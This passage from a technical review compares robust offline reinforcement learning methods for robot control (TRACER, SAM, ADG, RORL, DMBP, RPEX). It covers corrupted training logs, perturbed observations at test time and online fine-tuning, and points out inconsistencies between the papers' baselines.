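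ADG needs less tuning, since Liu and colleagues use the same threshold, window and starting stage in all their main tests. However, they support ζ = 0.20 by comparing the repaired Walker2d log with the clean original, which a user wouldn't have. ADG also needs trajectories in their original order, and the user has to decide whether to repair only the states or the actions and rewards too.

A method can also learn from examples to recognize false records. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) weights the logged actions by the output of a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two groups of data apart. The discriminator needs examples of clean data, so this approach depends on how well a user can identify them.

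### Rare but correct records

Each method could treat unusual but accurate data as corrupt. A robot close to falling may recover or collapse depending on small differences, so its possible returns vary widely even without corruption. TRACER would give data from these states less weight, although it is important for learning to stay upright. SAM could make V too smooth to represent the sharp drop in value between a recovering robot and a falling one.

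ADG's mistakes may be more serious because it overwrites the original entries. A collision can change a robot's speed abruptly, much as a false reading would, so ADG might overwrite a real event. Rescaling adds to the risk because it always gives the highest-scoring step a score of 1, so ADG alters at least one step even in a clean log. Liu and colleagues show a Hopper example in which repair barely changed the clean steps. They also measured how often the detector flagged clean steps on Walker2d, but not whether the flagged steps were the rare ones.

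The OGBench logs from Houssaini and colleagues would be a useful test of repair methods. Up to 40 percent of the actions in these logs are random, but they were probably recorded accurately. If the records are accurate, any change a repair method made to them would be an error.

### Whether the papers' baselines agree

The papers all use D4RL's medium-replay data, a corruption rate of 0.3 and mostly the same robots, but their protocols differ in other ways:

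| | Yang, Wang and colleagues (TRACER) | Xu and Chen (SAM) | Liu and colleagues (ADG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Elements in mixed corruption | s, a, r, s' | s, a, r | s, a, r |
| Selection for mixed corruption | Separate for each element | Separate for each element | Same steps for all three |
| Transitions left intact (arithmetic) | 24% | 34% | 49% |
| Critic used for adversarial changes | EDAC | Not named | IQL |

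The last column's 49 percent is a result of trajectory storage. The scores for the unmodified algorithms differ as well. Each cell gives the calculated average for IQL first and RIQL second:

| Corruption | Yang, Wang and colleagues | Xu and Chen | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 33.5 / 39.4 | 34.7 / 33.5 | 28.1 / 22.7 |
| Adversarial, states | 34.4 / 52.2 | 31.1 / 43.2 | 36.8 / 28.1 |
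| Random, mixed | 20.8 / 23.3 | 34.2 / 34.4 | 20.8 / 18.8 |
| Adversarial, mixed | 15.7 / 17.3 | 13.8 / 33.2 | 41.0 / 31.4 |

RIQL scores higher than IQL in every row of the TRACER paper but lower in every row of the ADG paper. Trajectory storage and training time may each explain part of this difference. In the ADG paper, Liu and colleagues trained both algorithms for 1,000 epochs, a third as long as in the TRACER paper.

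In the first column, the scores for single kinds of corruption match the 2023 benchmark exactly, including the ± figures, so Yang, Wang and colleagues probably copied them. Xu and Chen retrained RIQL with the benchmark's code and settings. On Hopper with randomly corrupted states, they obtained 44.1 ± 8.4, compared with 62.4 ± 1.8 in the benchmark. The choice of seeds alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

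These differences make it impossible to rank the new methods from their published scores. With randomly corrupted states, TRACER averages 43.2, IQL with SAM 46.1 and RIQL with ADG 44.5. However, ADG started from a log in which only about half the transitions were intact, compared with 70 percent for TRACER. None of these papers tests either of the other two methods.

More recent work doesn't establish how TRACER, SAM and ADG rank against each other. *RobustRLlib*, the 2026 library from Chen, Hu and colleagues, includes SynthER, which uses a diffusion model to generate additional training data, but the library tests changes in conditions after training. A direct comparison would run all three methods on the same corrupted trajectories with fixed settings. It could also test them in combination, since ADG changes the data, SAM the optimizer and TRACER the losses.

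## Corrupted training data compared with perturbed observations at test time

A faulty sensor can put false records into the log that a policy learns from. It can also give the policy false states later, when the policy runs. Most research addresses only one of these problems:

| | Corrupted training data | Perturbed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | Contains false records | Accurate |
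| Input to the deployed policy | True states | False states |
| Typical failure | The policy has learned a wrong action for the state | The policy takes an action suited to a different state |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the test-time problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ŝ. The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the environment computes the reward and next state from s. Most related work lets each feature of ŝ differ from its true value by at most ε, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

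### A smooth policy can still be wrong

A policy is smooth if similar states lead to similar actions. Suppose a robot's state is its tilt, s, and the right action is 0.5s. A policy that has learned this rule is smooth, because an observation error of 0.1 changes its action by only 0.05.

Suppose an attacker lowers 30 percent of the logged actions by 0.6, as in the earlier example of adversarial labels. Behavior cloning then learns 0.5s − 0.18. The slope is the same, so an observation error changes the action by the same amount as before. But the action is now 0.18 too low in every state, even with a perfect sensor.

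A policy trained on accurate data can still choose wrong actions when its observations are perturbed at test time. Suppose the right action is −1 for a negative tilt and 1 for a positive one. The policy can learn this jump and perform perfectly when it observes the true tilt. But an observation error of 0.1 can reverse its action whenever the true tilt is within 0.1 of zero. Smoothing the jump would make the policy less sensitive to such errors, but also less accurate near zero.

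### RORL

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, brought smoothing to offline learning. Their algorithm starts from SAC with 10 critics and a shared minimum target, then adds three terms:

- **Critic smoothing.** For each logged pair (s, a), the algorithm searches near s for the altered state ŝ where Q(ŝ, a) differs most from Q(s, a), and penalizes the squared difference. The penalty can be larger when the value at ŝ is the higher of the two.
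- **Pessimism near the data.** At randomly altered states, it lowers the critics' values for the policy's own actions. The reduction is larger where the critics disagree more.
- **Policy smoothing.** It searches for the nearby state that changes the policy's action distribution most, and penalizes that change.

The pessimism is there because smoothing can raise the value of a dangerous state. For example, if the state of a leaning robot has a value of 100 and leaning slightly further makes it fall, smoothing pulls the value of the falling state up toward 100.

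RORL did well even without perturbations. It averaged 85.7 over 15 robot datasets, compared with EDAC's published average of 82.9. EDAC used up to 50 critics on Hopper to get that result, and averaged 71.2 with only 10 critics.

Yang, Bai and colleagues then perturbed the observations in three ways, with ε up to 0.3:

| Perturbation | How it chooses ŝ |
|---|---|
| Random | A uniform draw within ε of s in each feature |
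| Action difference | The ŝ that changes the policy's action distribution most |
| Minimum Q | The ŝ that leads the policy to the action with the lowest value in the true state s |

They normalized the observations first, so an ε of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. The two adversarial methods use the tested agent's own policy, and minimum Q also uses its critics. The training-time attacks in the 2023 benchmark use a surrogate. To find ŝ, the researchers either took the worst of 50 random samples or ran 10 gradient steps from each of 20 starting points, and the gradient search did more damage.

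Yang, Bai and colleagues found RORL more robust than EDAC and SAC with 10 critics on the medium datasets, while random perturbations had little effect on any of these ensembles. In an ablation on Walker2d, the pessimism term mattered most and critic smoothing least. These tests used wider smoothing ranges (0.01 to 0.07) than the clean comparison (0.001 to 0.01), so its 85.7 average doesn't show how much the wider ranges reduce performance when observations are accurate.

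A later paper, *Robust Q-Learning against State Perturbations*, argues that smoothing does not protect enough against strong attacks. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) adds that RORL's performance may decline quickly as the noise grows, especially in environments with many state and action features.

### DMBP

The diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) leaves the policy unchanged and tries to recover the true state before the policy acts. At each step:

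1. It receives the noisy observation, the previous action and its own estimates of earlier states.
2. A diffusion model predicts the noise in the observation and removes it in stages.
3. It repeats this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.
4. The policy acts on the average, which also joins the history for the next step.

If a robot moves forward about 0.1 per step and its last estimated positions were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a next reading of 1.7 is probably wrong, and the model can move the estimate toward 1.3.

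Errors can accumulate because each estimate depends on earlier ones. If each estimate carries over 90 percent of the previous error and adds 0.1 of its own, the total error approaches 1.0. If only half carries over, the total approaches 0.2.

Ordinary diffusion training makes this worse, because the model trains on true histories but has to use estimated ones at test time. Yang and Xu therefore train the model on short sequences. It denoises the first state using the true history, then uses its own estimates as the history for later states. They report that DMBP makes existing offline algorithms significantly more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks. It can also fill in features that are missing because of a broken sensor.

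The values of ε in the DMBP and RORL papers are not comparable, because Yang and Xu perturb states without normalizing them.

More recent work points to practical limits of removing noise by diffusion. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that users have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and scale of noise. It also found that DMBP did poorly when simply added to a system whose sensors had unknown offsets, because it relies on a correct initial state. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), which uses a similar model in online learning, more diffusion steps slowed the agent down but did not reduce the return.

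DMBP cannot simply clean a corrupted log, because its diffusion model needs accurate states to learn from. Liu and colleagues, who include both DMBP authors, point this out in their paper on ADG, which repairs a log before training. ADG has to learn from partly false data, but it can use the steps after a suspect record as well as those before it. DMBP can't use later steps, because a deployed robot has to act before the next observation arrives.

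### False logs followed by false observations

Xu and colleagues trained several algorithms on logs with randomly corrupted states, actions and rewards, then perturbed the observations at test time with ε set to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. One version of the test used a single random perturbation. The other drew 50 and chose the one that most changed the action of a separately trained IQL policy.

RORL failed on these tasks. The decision transformer and RIQL lost much of their performance as ε grew, while Robust Decision Transformer, which adds dropout, label weighting and data correction, stayed stable even at ε = 0.5. Xu and colleagues also trained the algorithms on logs in which only the states, only the actions or only the rewards were corrupted. Robust Decision Transformer was again the most robust in each case on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks. Xu and colleagues left improvements on the three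 simulated robots to future work.

Xu and colleagues attribute RORL's failure to the corrupted data, but the type of algorithm and the size of the datasets may also matter. RORL trains its policy to maximize a critic, as do CQL and UWMSG, which both scored close to zero on the small Adroit datasets. RORL might fail on these datasets even without corruption. Training it on clean versions of them would show whether it does.

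The choice of attack may also favor the transformers, because a perturbation that changes an IQL policy's action may have less effect on a different kind of policy. RIQL is a modified IQL, so the attack probably transfers to it better than to a transformer that also receives 20 steps of history. Robust Decision Transformer's stability under random perturbations doesn't depend on this choice, so it is stronger evidence. A fair adversarial comparison would attack each policy directly, as Yang, Bai and colleagues did.

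### Whether robustness transfers

The combined test shows that an algorithm can handle both problems, but not that solving one helps with the other, because every policy tested was trained on corrupted data. If Robust Decision Transformer is also more stable than the decision transformer after training on clean data, the components that protect it against corrupted data probably also protect it directly against false observations. Embedding dropout is a plausible candidate, since it keeps the network from relying on any single feature. If Robust Decision Transformer is more stable only after training on corrupted data, it may just have learned a better policy from that data.

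Training RIQL and Robust Decision Transformer on clean logs and then perturbing their observations at test time would distinguish these explanations. Reporting the share of its unperturbed score that each algorithm keeps would also help, because a policy that already scores near zero can't drop by many points.

Some transfer seems most likely with state corruption, because it can train a policy on the kind of input the policy will later receive. Suppose the right action is again 0.5s, and s has a standard deviation of 1. Randomly corrupting 30 percent of the logged states at ε = 1 adds noise with an average variance of 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The best straight-line fit to the corrupted log then has a slope of 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45.

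This policy reacts slightly too weakly when observations are accurate. But if the deployed robot's observations contain the same mixture of noise, a slope of 0.45 minimizes the squared error in the action, so the corrupted log would produce a better policy than a clean log would. False actions have no such benefit, because the 0.18 error in the earlier example remains whether or not the observations are noisy.

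Smoothness may also help with corrupted training data, since sharpness-aware minimization improved IQL in Xu and Chen's tests. However, that method limits sensitivity to changes in the network's parameters, while RORL's smoothing limits sensitivity to changes in the state. Xu and Chen also didn't perturb the test observations. Adding RORL's policy-smoothing term to RIQL and testing it with and without each kind of error would be more informative.

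### Continued training online

In September 2025, He and colleagues studied a third case, in which an agent trained on a corrupted log continues to learn online from partly false records. The agent still observes true states while it acts.

He and colleagues argue that corruption harms exploration by making the policy heavy-tailed, so that it sometimes chooses actions far from its usual ones. This doesn't show up in a standard offline test because the policy always takes its most probable action there, whereas during exploration it samples its actions. If a policy has a 1 percent chance of a bad action at each step, it will take about 10 bad actions in a 1,000-step episode.

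On Hopper, IQL's policy had a kurtosis of about 0.3 after clean training and much higher after corrupted training, on a scale where a normal distribution scores 0. RIQL's policy had even heavier tails than IQL's, even though RIQL uses a Huber loss. These results are hard to interpret if the policy outputs a Gaussian distribution, as the official IQL does. A Gaussian policy cannot be heavy-tailed in any single state, so high kurtosis would have to come from pooling different states.

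Their method, RPEX, builds on policy expansion (PEX), which keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a new one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and PEX chooses between the two with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). RPEX adds a term to this weight:

exp(Q/α) + κ · (Q − V)/π(a|s)

Dividing by π(a|s), the probability density that the proposing policy gives the action, is called inverse probability weighting. It penalizes an action most when the critic rates it below average and the policy rarely chooses it. RPEX limits the ratio to between −10,000 and 100, so it can penalize bad actions far more than it rewards good ones.

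Suppose V = 0.8, and one proposed action has a Q-value of 1.0 and a density of 0.5, while the other has a Q-value of 0.5 and a density of 0.01. With the paper's settings of 1/α = 3 and κ = 0.1, PEX chooses the worse action 18 percent of the time and RPEX 7 percent.

However, the printed formula can give an action a negative weight, which isn't a valid probability. If the worse action's density were 0.001, for example, its weight would be about −25.5. The appendix derivation first puts the extra term inside the exponential, which keeps every weight positive, but then moves it outside without justification. Anyone reimplementing RPEX should check which version the code uses.

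The main experiment used medium-replay data for the three robots, with random corruption at a rate of 0.3 offline and 0.5 online. These are calculated averages for agents that start from RIQL, except for the last row, which comes from the paper:

| Corrupted element | After offline training | RIQL, continued | PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
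| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Online training with RPEX brings large gains when actions or rewards are corrupted. When states are corrupted, it only prevents most of the loss that the other methods suffer, and the agent ends up slightly worse than before online training. This harm must come through training on the stored records, because false states never reach the agent during exploration in the setup used by He and colleagues. They suggest instead that false states disrupt the choice of actions during exploration.

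RPEX's gains under state corruption may not come from inverse probability weighting alone. For these tests, He and colleagues also trained the new policy with a different imitation weight, replacing IQL's exp(βA) with exp(−ηA²), where A is the advantage and η = 3. An action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 0.05 instead of about 20. Actions with large positive or negative advantages therefore have little effect on the policy, which makes sense if corrupted states have made the critic's estimates unreliable. In their ablation, this change significantly improved robustness to state corruption, but the standard weight worked better for corruption of the other elements.

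The results for states were better on the large AntMaze mazes, with less corruption. RPEX raised the average from 25.0 to 36.0 with corrupted states and from 28.3 to 32.3 with corrupted next states. PEX did not improve results overall.

He and colleagues also tested agents that learned offline from false next states on Walker2d but stored accurate records online. PEX raised the score from 80.0 to 94.8 and RPEX to 98.9, but the difference between the two methods is well within the variation between seeds. When the online records contained false next states at twice the usual scale and a rate of 0.3, PEX fell to 37.6 and RPEX to 77.8. RPEX's benefit on this task therefore seems to come mainly from handling new false records rather than from correcting what the agent learned offline. The experiment doesn't test false states given to the agent while it explores, which a faulty sensor on a real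 robot would also produce.
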